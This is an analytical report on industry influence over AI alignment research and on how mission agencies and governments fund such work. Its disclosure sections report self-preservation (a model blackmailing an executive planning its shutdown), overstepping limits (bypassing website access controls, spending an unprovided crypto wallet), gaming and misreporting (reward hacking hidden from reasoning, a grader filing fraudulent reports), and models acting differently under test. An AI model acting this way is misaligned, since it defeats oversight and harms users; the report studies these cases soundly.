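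Publishing methods may not be enough to remove the difference. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of 303 trials funded only by industry and 80% of 106 with mixed funding. Trials with a public protocol were no less likely to favour the sponsor than trials without one.

Some other industries have much larger gaps between the findings of industry-funded and other studies. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, discusses studies of milk, juice and soft drinks. None of the 16 intervention studies funded solely by industry reported an unfavourable outcome, compared with seven of the other 19. A review cited in *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* found that 95.1% of e-cigarette studies without financial conflicts of interest reported potential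 harm, compared with 7.7% of those with tobacco industry funding. These gaps vary too much to give a single number that would apply to AI.

The Cochrane result applies poorly to AI for other reasons too. Different teams can test the same drug on similar patients, but outsiders usually can't repeat a lab's experiment on an unreleased model. It is also hard to tell which alignment results favour the funder. A paper showing that a model deceives its users is bad for sales, but it may help the lab look responsible or argue that its models are extraordinarily capable. But in AI too, a study can pass the usual quality checks and still come from a biased selection of studies.

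### Is Big Tech like Big Tobacco?

Abdalla and Abdalla argued in 2020 that technology companies were gaining the same kinds of influence over universities that tobacco companies once had. They checked whether computer science professors at Berkeley, MIT, Stanford and Toronto had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among professors whose funding they could determine, 52% had, as had 58% of those who had published on the ethics or social effects of AI. When they also counted past jobs and graduate funding, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers with enough information had financial ties to at least one of the companies.

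They also found that all but one of the ethics workshops held between 2015 and 2019 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had an organiser with current or recent ties to these companies. The exception was a workshop on financial services, whose organisers came from banks.

These numbers measure how common the ties were, but not how they affected the research. The share of professors who had taken company money was 58% both among all those working on AI and among the ethics researchers, which suggests that companies were funding AI in general rather than targeting their critics. Published information was insufficient to classify 16 of the 49 ethics researchers, so the true share among them could be anywhere from 39% to 71%. The count also treated a small award from ten years ago the same as a large current grant.

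A financial tie also doesn't necessarily keep a researcher from criticizing industry. Mohamed Abdalla wrote one of the sharper criticisms of company funding after interning at Google, which would have put him in the study's broader category.

"The Grey Hoodie Project" acknowledges several weaknesses in its comparison of technology companies with tobacco companies. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and the effects of an algorithm are harder to trace than a death from lung cancer. The paper does not claim that the technology companies' influence was deliberate, because no lawsuit had exposed files like those of the tobacco companies. It uses the tobacco comparison partly to provoke a gut reaction, because colleagues had been dismissing conflicts of interest as something peer review would handle. The comparison may attract attention, but it also invites readers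 to assume bad faith that nobody has shown.

A further objection, specific to alignment, is that tobacco companies denied a danger they privately recognised, while several AI companies publicly warn that their technology could be catastrophic. But a company that wants people to worry about future AI could still play down the faults of the model it is selling now, which weakens the objection.

Abdalla and Abdalla would accept company money for some technical problems but want anyone studying a technology's effects on society to be financially independent. Alignment research often involves both kinds of work. A count of industry funding in the field today would also need to include donated computing power, grants from philanthropists who made their money in AI, and funding from Anthropic, which did not exist in 2020.

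### What the labs hold back

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its reviews of research papers and introduced a six-month wait for generative AI papers it considered strategic. Some current and former staff said it had become harder to publish results that made Gemini models look worse than their rivals. A six-month wait is much harder to justify for a paper about a weakness that affects people already using a model than for one that would help a competitor build a better model.

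The policy researcher Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, saying that the company's many reviews made it hard to publish on all the subjects that mattered to him. The economist Tom Cunningham left in 2025, and *Wired* reported that he had told colleagues the economics team was drifting from research towards advocacy for the company. Until 2024, OpenAI also asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

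None of these accounts describes a company suppressing an alignment experiment. Brundage worked on policy and Cunningham on economics. Abdalla and Abdalla cite Google documents with instructions for scientists to "strike a positive tone", but those concerned research on sensitive topics generally. When Jan Leike left OpenAI's superalignment team, he publicly complained about priorities and computing power, not censorship. Still, the same companies approve alignment papers, and people who stay have more reason to keep quiet than people who leave.

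Test results for new models can also appear late. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests, although it had promised governments to publish such information. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said the model had been tested before release. That may well be true, but without the results, customers could not judge whether the tests had found anything serious. Google published a card weeks later.

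### Findings that embarrass the payer

The labs have also published findings that could worry customers and that a tobacco company would have kept secret. In 2025 Anthropic gave models control of email at a fictional company and let them discover that an executive planned to shut them down. Its own Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. Anthropic had designed the situation to leave the model few other options, so the figure does not predict behaviour in real offices.

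Google's case, from October 2026, concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by a shortcut that doesn't do the task properly. People can catch some of this by reading the thoughts a model writes before it answers. In one small training run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally affected these thoughts too. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's thoughts, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks not mentioned in the thoughts rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

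Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently. If the total grew by 26%, it would take 126 at the end, 46 of them silently, which is roughly four times as many silent shortcuts. In a similar run where the grader could not see the model's thoughts, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause of the increase in silent ones.

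*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Other labs can avoid the same mistake at no cost, so the spillover is large. Google gave up little by publishing the result, since the run was not part of any product. Publishing it is therefore only weak evidence that the company would publish a similar result about a model with a billion users.

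OpenAI's disclosures involve more serious behaviour. In September 2026 the company announced a voluntary reporting process in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that it was also introducing a new way for staff to report safety problems. A month later the company's list had 19 cases, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

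In one case, a model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, although its written reasoning included doubts about whether this was ethical. The automated grader did not consistently mark the behaviour as wrong. Another model found the details of a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, and spent some of the money to complete its task. In the most recent case, from 6 October, a model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of its own findings.

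The last case and the inconsistent grading are especially unflattering because they expose faults in OpenAI's safety process as well as in its models. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading, extended its monitoring and cut models off from the live internet during training and testing. Writing about another disclosure in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for pausing internal use of a model to build safeguards and for describing the problem in detail. He also worries that people have become numb to such reports.

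### What can a disclosure prove?

A company's report of its own failure is good evidence that the failure happened, since the company has little reason to invent one. It also shows that someone at the company was looking for failures. But readers can't tell whether the company published all the failures it found. They would see 19 incidents whether the company had 19 and published them all or had 60 and published the 19 least damaging.

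Readers of the Council for Tobacco Research's 2,600 papers likewise couldn't tell what its lawyers had refused to fund. A better test is whether outsiders keep finding things that a company left out. This happened at least once before OpenAI's framework, when Reuters exposed an incident involving a wiki. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI's reply that it had considered the incident similar to examples it had already shared, and that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for what to report. The explanation is plausible, but it also confirms that the company was deciding for itself what outsiders needed to know.

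There is a way to estimate how many incidents are missing, if two people or organisations compile lists independently. Ecologists use it to count fish. If one list has *a* incidents, the other has *b*, and *m* appear on both, the estimated total is

N = a × b / m

Suppose an outside investigator found 12 incidents at OpenAI, and 6 of them were among the 19 on the company's own list. The estimated total would be 19 × 12 / 6, or 38, so half would be missing from OpenAI's list. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. But companies tend to disclose incidents that outsiders already know about, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

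*Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, and is a start towards a second list. But the catalogue is not an independent sample if some of its documents come from the companies. The investigator would need to search the labs' logs.

### The best-supported distortion

Of the four distortions, selective or delayed publication is the best documented at AI companies. The evidence includes DeepMind's reported waiting period, the missing model card, the accounts of people who left OpenAI and the incident Reuters exposed. It shows that companies control what they publish and when, but not yet that they are more likely to withhold an alignment result because it is unwelcome.

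There is a reasonable case that industry funding distorts which questions researchers ask, but this effect is harder to separate from other explanations. For instance, labs publish little on the risks of models already in use, but Strauss and colleagues found that universities don't publish much more. There is some evidence that funding also affects how research is designed and described, such as companies presenting benchmarks that track capability as measures of safety. But no study has compared company and independent alignment papers the way Lundh and colleagues compared trials.

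To measure selective publication, researchers would need a register that lists each alignment study and safety evaluation before anyone knows the result. They could then compare how many welcome and unwelcome results a company published, and how long each took to publish. They would also need to know which papers the company's reviewers delayed or changed, and why. Negative results often go unpublished everywhere, so the register should cover universities and nonprofits too.

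For each incident, the register would need the dates when it happened, when the company noticed it and when the company published it. Without the second date, readers could mistake slow detection for concealment. For instance, OpenAI's model spent the cryptocurrency on 26 June, but the company did not discover this until September and published the case in October. Most of that delay was a failure of monitoring, which calls for a different remedy from a reluctance to publish.

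If a company kept such a register itself, it could decide what to enter. An outside body would therefore have to hold the entries and check a random sample against the company's records. Its role would be closer to that of the Health Effects Institute, which oversees research on vehicle exhaust that carmakers help pay for.

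## When have mission agencies worked, and what did they need?

A government can pay for research on the hazards of AI without having an AI product of its own to protect. It can do this through a mission agency, a public body that funds research to reach a stated practical goal. American mission agencies helped develop wartime radar, mass-produced penicillin and the internet. They have also spent heavily on systems that nobody used, including some in AI.

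### The wartime research office

In June 1940 Vannevar Bush and a few colleagues persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee that would apply civilian science to weapons. It began with eight members and no other staff. A year later Roosevelt expanded it into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), with Bush in charge. OSRD spent $536 million, nearly $8 billion in 2020 prices, through more than 2,500 contracts (Gross and Sampat 2020, *Organizing Crisis Innovation*).

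OSRD paid universities and companies to do the research. It looked first for whoever could produce the best results fastest, and considered cost only when other things were equal. MIT received 23% of the money and the California Institute of Technology 17%. OSRD worked on what the armed forces needed, although Bush argued after the war that scientists should choose their own questions. He recalled that most of the worthwhile programmes began when civilian specialists met officers who knew the problem in the field.

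An OSRD contract paid for research and did not promise a finished device. It stated the problem and a due date for the final report, and left the method to the researchers. Contracts ran for short periods, such as six months, and the agency extended them if the work was going well. OSRD could review a proposal within a week. Researchers usually started work once they had a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed a contract.

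This speed cost money. OSRD at first paid universities a flat 50% of labour costs for overheads, and companies 100%, and its accountants later found that about half of the largest contractors had received too much. Several companies refused to take part until OSRD let them patent their inventions, with a free licence for military use.

OSRD also backed several solutions to the same problem at once. In 1942 it was supporting five methods of making the explosive material for an atomic bomb, and its scientists proposed building pilot plants for all five before any had proved workable. If each method had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. Trying them one after another would give the same odds but could take five times as long.

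The malaria programme depended heavily on its users. OSRD supported animal tests of more than 14,000 compounds, but the best new drug, chloroquine, arrived too late for the war. Atabrine, an existing drug, protected the troops instead. Soldiers had avoided it because of its side effects, but once researchers had established that it was safe and effective, General MacArthur more or less ordered his men to take it.

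Gross and Sampat warn against copying OSRD for every emergency. OSRD had an almost unlimited budget, a stock of basic science to draw on, and scientists whose friends and relatives were at the front. The government was also the main buyer of what the office produced. Nobody can say which of these features was essential, and much of the evidence comes from the people who ran the office.

OSRD's effects on American invention seem to have lasted for decades. ITIF's *R&D Spending During WWII Spurred a Sustained Wave of Innovation* (2023) summarises a separate study by Gross and Sampat, which measured the share of each technology cluster's patents that OSRD had funded. A cluster with twice the share in the 1940s had about 30% more patents by 1970 and more than twice as many high-tech manufacturing jobs in 1980. Some of these clusters might have grown faster anyway, since OSRD chose the strongest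 institutions it could find. But the figures suggest that a crash programme can leave behind skilled people and new industries as well as its intended product.

### The ARPA model

In 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, the US Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now called DARPA. By 2018 it had about 100 programme managers, who oversaw $3 billion a year of research outside the agency. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), AI grew as a field largely on public money, most of it from DARPA and other parts of the Defense Department.

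Other American departments have since copied DARPA. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) identifies four features that DARPA shares with ARPA-E, the Energy Department's version, which opened in 2009. The first is flexible administration. Both agencies have few layers of management, can hire outside the usual civil service rules, and can write unusual contracts. The other three are the programme managers' powers to design programmes, choose projects and manage them actively. These managers come from universities, companies or elsewhere in government, and leave after three to five years.

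At ARPA-E, a new manager may spend up to 18 months talking to researchers and companies before the agency approves a programme. The programme might then give ten teams $3 million each for three years. For a battery programme in 2010, the manager required a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour of storage, which was low enough to transform the electricity industry. Companies in the field later adopted that figure as their benchmark.

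ARPA-E asks outside experts to score proposals, but its managers don't have to follow the scores. About half of the projects it funded between 2009 and 2015 would have been rejected if it had ranked proposals by average score. Averages favour proposals that nobody dislikes. If four reviewers all give one proposal 7 out of 10, and give another 10, 10, 4 and 3, the first has the higher average, 7 to 6.75. A manager who thinks the two enthusiastic reviewers saw something the others missed can choose the second.

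Teams then report every quarter, and the manager can change their budget, milestones or deadline. ARPA-E expanded projects more often than it cut them, but it was far more likely to end projects that missed major milestones. Azoulay and colleagues think the four features depend on each other. A manager who bets on controversial proposals, for example, needs the power to stop the ones that fail. This is plausible, but they note that nobody has tested it.

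The model relies heavily on individual managers' judgement. A weak manager can waste a whole programme, and a manager who leaves after three years may never have to answer for the results.

### Where the model should work

One of Azoulay and colleagues' three conditions for using the ARPA model is that the research has a practical mission with measurable goals and intermediate steps. They doubt that the BRAIN Initiative, an American programme to revolutionise understanding of the human brain, would suit an ARPA, because there is no practical way to measure how well scientists understand the brain.

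The technology should also be young. As people put more effort into a technology, its performance often follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then slowly again. The ARPA model suits the bottom of the curve, where an idea exists but few people have worked on it. Azoulay and colleagues place this work in a corner of Edison's quadrant, Stokes's category for pure applied research. It may require new science, but only as a means to the technology.

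The last condition is an inefficient innovation system, in which obstacles keep good ideas from being developed and adopted. A company with a new energy technology may need a lot of capital to build a demonstration plant, and then has to compete with established suppliers immediately. A small drug company has an easier path because it can take a compound through early trials and then sell itself to a larger company.

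### The internet, ARPA-E and Homeland Security

DARPA's most famous success is the ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew. Robert Taylor, a programme manager in the 1960s, wanted to connect the computers of the research groups the agency funded. He gave the contract to a team that included the small firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, rather than to the large defence company Raytheon, because he thought the team would be a better cultural fit. DARPA funded both the network's builders and its first users, so it did not have to search for a customer.

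Even so, most people outside the research world had not heard of the internet until the mid-1990s. A review after five or ten years would have missed most of its value. Mission agencies are also hard to judge because major successes can be rare. If one project in a thousand transforms an industry, an agency that funds 500 projects has about a 61% chance (0.999^500) of having no such success. ARPA-E had produced nothing comparable to the internet by 2018, but that is weak evidence against it.

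The intermediate results for ARPA-E are fairly good. Its awards led to more patents than similar awards from other parts of the Energy Department and at least as many publications, and were more likely to produce both. But a National Academies committee thought the agency needed to rethink how it helped teams bring their technology to market. Azoulay and colleagues all worked on that committee's review, two as members and two as consultants, so they know ARPA-E well but are not complete outsiders.

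The Department of Homeland Security got its own version of DARPA, called HSARPA, in 2002. It was supposed to find technology for customs officers, the Secret Service and the Coast Guard, so it had obvious users. It has never had a reputation like DARPA's. There is little published evidence about why, but a likely reason is its lack of independence. Its director reported to the official in charge of the department's science directorate, while ARPA-E's director reports directly to the Secretary of Energy.

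### An AI programme from idea to termination

DARPA's Strategic Computing programme spent about $1 billion on AI and computing between 1983 and 1993. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted to pay for general advances in hardware and software and let the applications come later. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, thought politicians would not fund that, so he built the proposal around three military systems. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes what happened to those systems.

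The Pilot's Associate was to be a computer assistant for fighter pilots. DARPA first paid for studies, which concluded that five expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from specialists) could divide the work. One would plan the mission, for instance, and another would check the aircraft for faults. The Air Force liked the idea, and its engineers did most of the direct planning. In 1986 DARPA awarded $8.8 million to McDonnell and $13.2 million to Lockheed. Both companies were willing to cover half the development costs because they hoped the work would help them win the contract for the next fighter.

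In March 1988, Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve and replanned a mission in a simulator. It took 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' worth of computing, but this didn't worry anyone because DARPA expected computers to become fast enough within a few years, which they did. After another successful demonstration in 1989, the Air Force began preparing the system for conditions closer to combat.

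The project then ran into trouble. The software could not recognise certain manoeuvres and predict where they would lead. The expert systems sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice, and Lockheed had to invent a way to work out what the pilot was trying to do. By about 1991 it was clear that the assistant would not go into service. Two Air Force managers wrote that year that the design had often needed "nonexistent technology". They also complained that nobody had good techniques for verifying such systems.

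The other two applications had different customers and different technical problems:

| Application | Customer | Early commitment from the customer | Extra computing power needed | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot's Associate | Air Force | Led much of the planning | About 10 times | Never entered service |
| Battle management | Navy | Money and places to test it | 10 to 100 times | In use by 1987 |
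| Autonomous Land Vehicle | Army | None | About 1,000 times | One of the programme's biggest disappointments |

The Navy's system helped commanders track ships and plan operations. DARPA's team installed it at Pearl Harbor, in a room near the fleet's headquarters. The system received the same live data as the headquarters but could not affect real operations. Naval officers tried each version and told the developers what to change. Some planning tasks that had taken 15 hours soon took 90 minutes with the system.

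The Army saw no urgent need for a driverless scouting vehicle, but DARPA went ahead because it hoped the project would advance computer vision. Officials asked vision researchers for realistic targets. Clinton Kelly, who was organising the applications, thought their answers were too cautious and raised them by about 20%. The researchers objected, and the two sides compromised. Driverless cars eventually worked, partly thanks to races that DARPA held two decades later.

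A committed customer seems to help a great deal, but it can't make up for missing technology. The Navy project had such a customer and succeeded, though it also had an easier task and tested its system on real data from early on. The Air Force was just as keen, but its project failed because some of the technology did not exist. The Army's vehicle had neither a committed customer nor adequate technology, so we can't tell from its failure which mattered more.

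The programme as a whole also kept changing direction. Managers tried at least eight times to impose a structure on it, according to *Computer technology*, John Alic's 2003 review in *Issues in Science and Technology* of a history of the programme. Alic still thinks it is misleading to call the programme a failure, because new military systems can take 15 or 20 years to reach the field.

### What grants do better

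Most public research money goes out through grants. Scientists propose their own projects and other scientists judge them. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a standard grant lasts three to five years and pays for a project with defined deliverables. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder, instead chooses people. It supports them for five years, usually renews their funding at least once, and lets them change direction whenever they like.

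Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 69 Hughes investigators with 348 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied mostly on NIH funding. They weighted the second group to resemble the first before the Hughes appointments, then compared how each group's output changed. They estimated that the Hughes programme increased a scientist's publications by 39%, and publications among the most-cited 1% by 96%.

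Hughes investigators also published 35% more papers that did worse than any of their own earlier ones, which suggests that they were taking more risks. The difference in successful papers appeared only after four or five years. The institute still ended support for about 16% of investigators at the first review and 28% of the rest at the second.

The comparison has weaknesses. Hughes investigators had more money, and did not publish more papers per dollar. The institute may also have been good at spotting people who were about to do something new. Nintil's *HHMI and NIH* questions whether such a large effect is real, and whether a scheme for a small elite would work on a larger scale. But Hughes investigators had more flops, which we would not expect if the institute had merely picked the most talented people.

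The ARPA model gives researchers less freedom, but it moves much of that freedom to the programme manager, who can explore by starting and dropping unusual projects. These results therefore don't necessarily count against the model. Both systems can support an idea that a panel would reject. The Hughes approach makes more sense when only the researcher can tell which direction is promising, and an ARPA when several groups need to work towards the same goal.

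A funder with a goal also has to persuade scientists to work on it. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied how scientists responded when the NIH offered money for particular topics. As the American Council on Science and Health's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* explains, the paper used grant data from 2002 to 2009 and measured how closely each topic matched a scientist's past work by comparing the wording of the funding call with the scientist's earlier abstracts.

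Money had some effect, but similarity had much more. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times as much effect on applications as being at the 80th percentile. In an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated that getting a scientist to change topic by one standard deviation, a fairly small shift, took four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

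That implies a rise from about $330,000 to $1.33 million a year. Moving 100 scientists that far would cost an extra $100 million annually, more than a quarter of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. The figure comes from biomedical research and may be too high for mathematicians, who have no laboratories to refit. Myers's published paper also suggests that targeted grants may be worth the extra cost because more productive scientists pursue them. Still, a funder would save money by choosing alignment problems close to what people already study, such as AI debate for complexity theorists.

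### Does alignment have a measurable goal?

Alignment research has a practical mission, but only parts of it have goals that a programme manager could measure. One such part is building monitors that watch a company's AI agents for sabotage. If the agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful, a monitor that catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day. If the staff can check only about 100, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. A manager could set that rate as a goal, much as ARPA-E set a target price for batteries.

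It is hard to tell whether a team has met the target, because a model, unlike a battery, may behave differently when it detects a test. At a minimum, the programme would need a separate group to plant faults in models and keep those faults secret from the teams building the monitors.

Other parts of alignment resemble the BRAIN Initiative. Nobody has a good measure of how completely researchers understand a neural network, so a programme to reverse-engineer one would have trouble setting milestones. Agent foundations has the same problem. A finished proof is easy to recognise, but a manager can't easily tell whether a theorist who has proved nothing for two years is stuck or nearly there.

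### Is it a young technology in an inefficient system?

Much of alignment research is young enough for a mission agency to be useful. Monitoring AI agents, translating a model's activations into text and using one AI system to check another all work to some extent and have plenty of room to improve. Preference training is more mature, and companies already pay for it.

However, alignment methods may not keep improving along one curve. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning becomes less useful if the next model reasons without writing anything down. More effort on the same method might then produce less safety each year. A manager who can move money between projects could respond better than a funder with fixed five-year grants.

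Companies also have too little incentive to fund alignment research, because they capture little of the benefit of preventing a rare catastrophe. A mission agency can pay for the research, but money alone won't give its researchers access to the AI labs' models.

### Is there a user ready for the results?

DARPA has run a programme close to alignment that had no single obvious customer. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) presented it to potential bidders in August 2016. Eleven teams worked on models that could explain their decisions, another studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory handled evaluation. According to the call for proposals, quoted in *DARPA accepting proposals for explainable AI*, the final product would be a library of software tools "available for further refinement and transition into defense or commercial applications",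 which left open who would adopt them.

The programme's timing was also unlucky. DARPA conceived it in 2015 and set two problems, classifying events in multimedia data and explaining the decisions of autonomous systems in simulated missions. Research began in 2017, and by the time the programme ended in 2021, large language models had changed what people most needed explained.

The main users of most alignment research would be the frontier labs. They already want monitors for their own agents, so they would probably use one that works and costs little to run. They have less reason to adopt a method that makes a model slower or delays its release, and no government agency can order them to use it, as MacArthur could order his troops to take atabrine. Governments have some influence because they buy AI, but they are a small part of the market. DARPA has the same difficulty with computer chips,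 because the armed forces need them but buy only a small share of those sold.

AI labs could work with outside researchers much as the Navy did at Pearl Harbor. A lab could run an outside team's monitor on a live copy of its agents' activity, in a system that can't interfere with real work, and tell the team where the monitor failed. The team would not need to see everything. Most of the Carnegie Mellon researchers who worked on a version of the Navy's system for ships had no security clearance. They developed it on made-up data, delivered a new version twice a year and waited to hear how it had done. This was slow, but the Navy got a useful system without showing outsiders its secrets.

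### The case for and against an alignment ARPA

The case for a mission agency for alignment is that the field has an urgent purpose, many young methods and too little private incentive to develop them. A good manager could fund several methods, compare them on the same test and drop the weak ones. The manager could also bring together theorists, engineers and labs that would not otherwise cooperate.

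The case against an alignment agency is that the field's most important goals may be the hardest to measure. Teams that must meet a milestone every quarter will work on whatever raises their score, and a high score could give a lab false confidence. The agency would also have to hire people who understand frontier models, and the labs pay them far more. Many of its managers would expect to work for a lab afterwards, which might make them reluctant to embarrass one.

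With eighteen months of planning and three years of research, a programme that started now would run until the middle of 2031. The methods of the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development, which included approval in a week and six-month contracts, would suit short timelines better. They would waste more money, but a government that believed the danger was close might accept that, as Roosevelt's did.

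The mission-agency model seems a good fit for monitoring, control and better safety tests, where a manager can set a target and a lab could try the result. It is a poor fit for theory and for fully explaining neural networks, which look more like the work that the Howard Hughes Medical Institute supports.

Even when it funds monitoring research, an alignment agency should find a user early. In the 2000s DARPA's director, Tony Tether, often refused to fund a project unless one of the armed services had budgeted money to continue it. An alignment agency could ask a lab to agree in advance to test any monitor that met the target. But the share of DARPA's money going to academic researchers fell by half under Tether. An agency that funded only what the labs had agreed to test would also neglect the research the labs least want to see.

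## How have governments funded alignment research so far?

Britain has tried two ways of paying for alignment research. Its AI Security Institute gives grants to researchers who propose their own projects. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which borrows much of the ARPA model, runs a programme whose director can change its direction while it is running. The United States let one safety programme lapse and launched another in June 2026. All these efforts are young, so there is more evidence about how they choose projects and keep staff than about what they have discovered.

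### The Alignment Project

The British government set up the institute in November 2023 inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Much of its work is testing, and DSIT reports that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. It also employs alignment researchers and funds research elsewhere.

The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025. The government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists three kinds of support: grants, cloud computing from Amazon, and private investment for companies with alignment products to sell. Canadian and Australian public bodies have joined the fund, alongside companies and philanthropists. Manifund notes that most individual funders' contributions are unpublished. OpenAI's £5.6 million is known, but outsiders can't tell how much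 of the fund's £27 million is public money.

The roughly 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. According to the UK AI Security Institute, its staff assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, the quality of the team and whether anyone could act on the results. They then helped the 101 shortlisted applicants improve their budgets and plans, including their explanations of how the research would make AI safer. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. About one in thirteen applicants got a grant, and the average grant was roughly £450,000.

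A lack of money probably limited the number of grants more than a lack of good proposals did. Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, was publicly asking for donors before the later partners joined. He posted that about 100 applications were very promising and that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short. The new partners brought £12 million, slightly below that range, and 41 shortlisted proposals were not funded.

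One grant creates a possible conflict of interest because it went to LawZero, whose founder, Yoshua Bengio, also sits on the project's advisory board. The institute says reviewers and a separate moderation board assess the proposals, and there is no sign that he judged his own organisation's bid. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, but a public fund could easily publish its rules for handling them.

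### What the grants pay for

LawZero is building Scientist AI, a system that people should find easier to inspect and trust. One part tracks the source and reliability of web text so that the model can separate fact from opinion and is less likely to pick up bad habits from the way people talk online. In another part, one component proposes hypotheses and a second checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to pursue hidden aims. However, the components can exchange readable messages that don't reflect everything they compute.

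The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information, which economists use for tasks such as designing auctions where bidders do best by stating honestly what they would pay. Part of the project concerns memory. An operator can ask an AI system the same question twice with no record of its first answer, whereas a human witness can't be made to forget an earlier interview. A lying system would then find it harder to answer consistently. This is only an illustration, but it shows why rules for AI systems could differ from rules for people.

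At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Most optimisers behave somewhat like a ball rolling downhill with friction, which comes to rest in a valley that researchers can't easily predict. The Stanford method, Energy Conserving Descent, removes the friction, so the ball keeps moving and its behaviour follows a known probability distribution. Researchers might then be able to predict how likely training is to end in a given kind of solution, and steer it away from misaligned ones. The project will test whether this works at a meaningful scale.

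Canada contributes through CIFAR, a research organisation with government and private funding. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four projects that each get C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. Each grant is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's average. The four projects bring the total in the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme at CIFAR to sixteen.

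One of the four, led by Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta, is about measuring failures so rare that ordinary testing would never find them. Statisticians have standard tools for this. Suppose a harmful action takes three steps, and the model takes each step one time in 100 once it has taken the step before. The full sequence then happens once in a million attempts. A tester who can restart the model after each step needs only a few thousand attempts per step to estimate each rate, and can multiply the three:

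1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

This works only if the tester knows which steps lead to the failure, which is much of the difficulty with language models.

The AI Security Institute announced the first grants in February 2026, so it is too early to judge theoretical projects by their results. The fund's future is a more immediate concern. In February the institute planned to open the next round that summer. By August, its page *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute still expected to offer other academic grants.

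Those grants may be smaller. The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 and covers AI security more broadly, offers £50,000 to £200,000. According to its *Grants* page, the institute normally pays monthly in arrears, once grantees have reported on their milestones. A university can cover a few months of salaries while it waits, but a new nonprofit may not be able to. An earlier scheme supported 20 projects on how society can withstand AI failures, which is useful work but mostly not alignment research.

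### Safeguarded AI changes course

ARIA's £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, began in 2024. It aimed to show that powerful AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade governments and companies to deploy such AI only behind a "gatekeeper".

For example, an AI system might plan the running of a power grid. Engineers would first write a mathematical model of the grid and a rule for the plans. The rule might be that no plan may raise the chance of a blackout by more than one in a million compared with doing nothing. The AI would submit each plan with a certificate, a piece of mathematics showing that the plan obeys the rule. A small, trusted program would check the certificate and block the plan if the check failed.

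The scheme relies on certificates being much easier to check than to find. For example, engineers can prove that a disturbed system will settle down by finding a quantity that falls at every moment until the system comes to rest, as energy does for a marble in a bowl. Finding such a quantity for a power grid can be very hard, but an AI can search for it. People still have to check the model and the rule. If the engineers left winter storms out of their model, a storm could still cause a blackout even though the certificate was valid.

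ARIA had planned to pay a team to develop specialised AI for this work, but it dropped the plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the needed abilities anyway. Applications were about to close when he told colleagues that he would probably select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and the chief executive both agreed.

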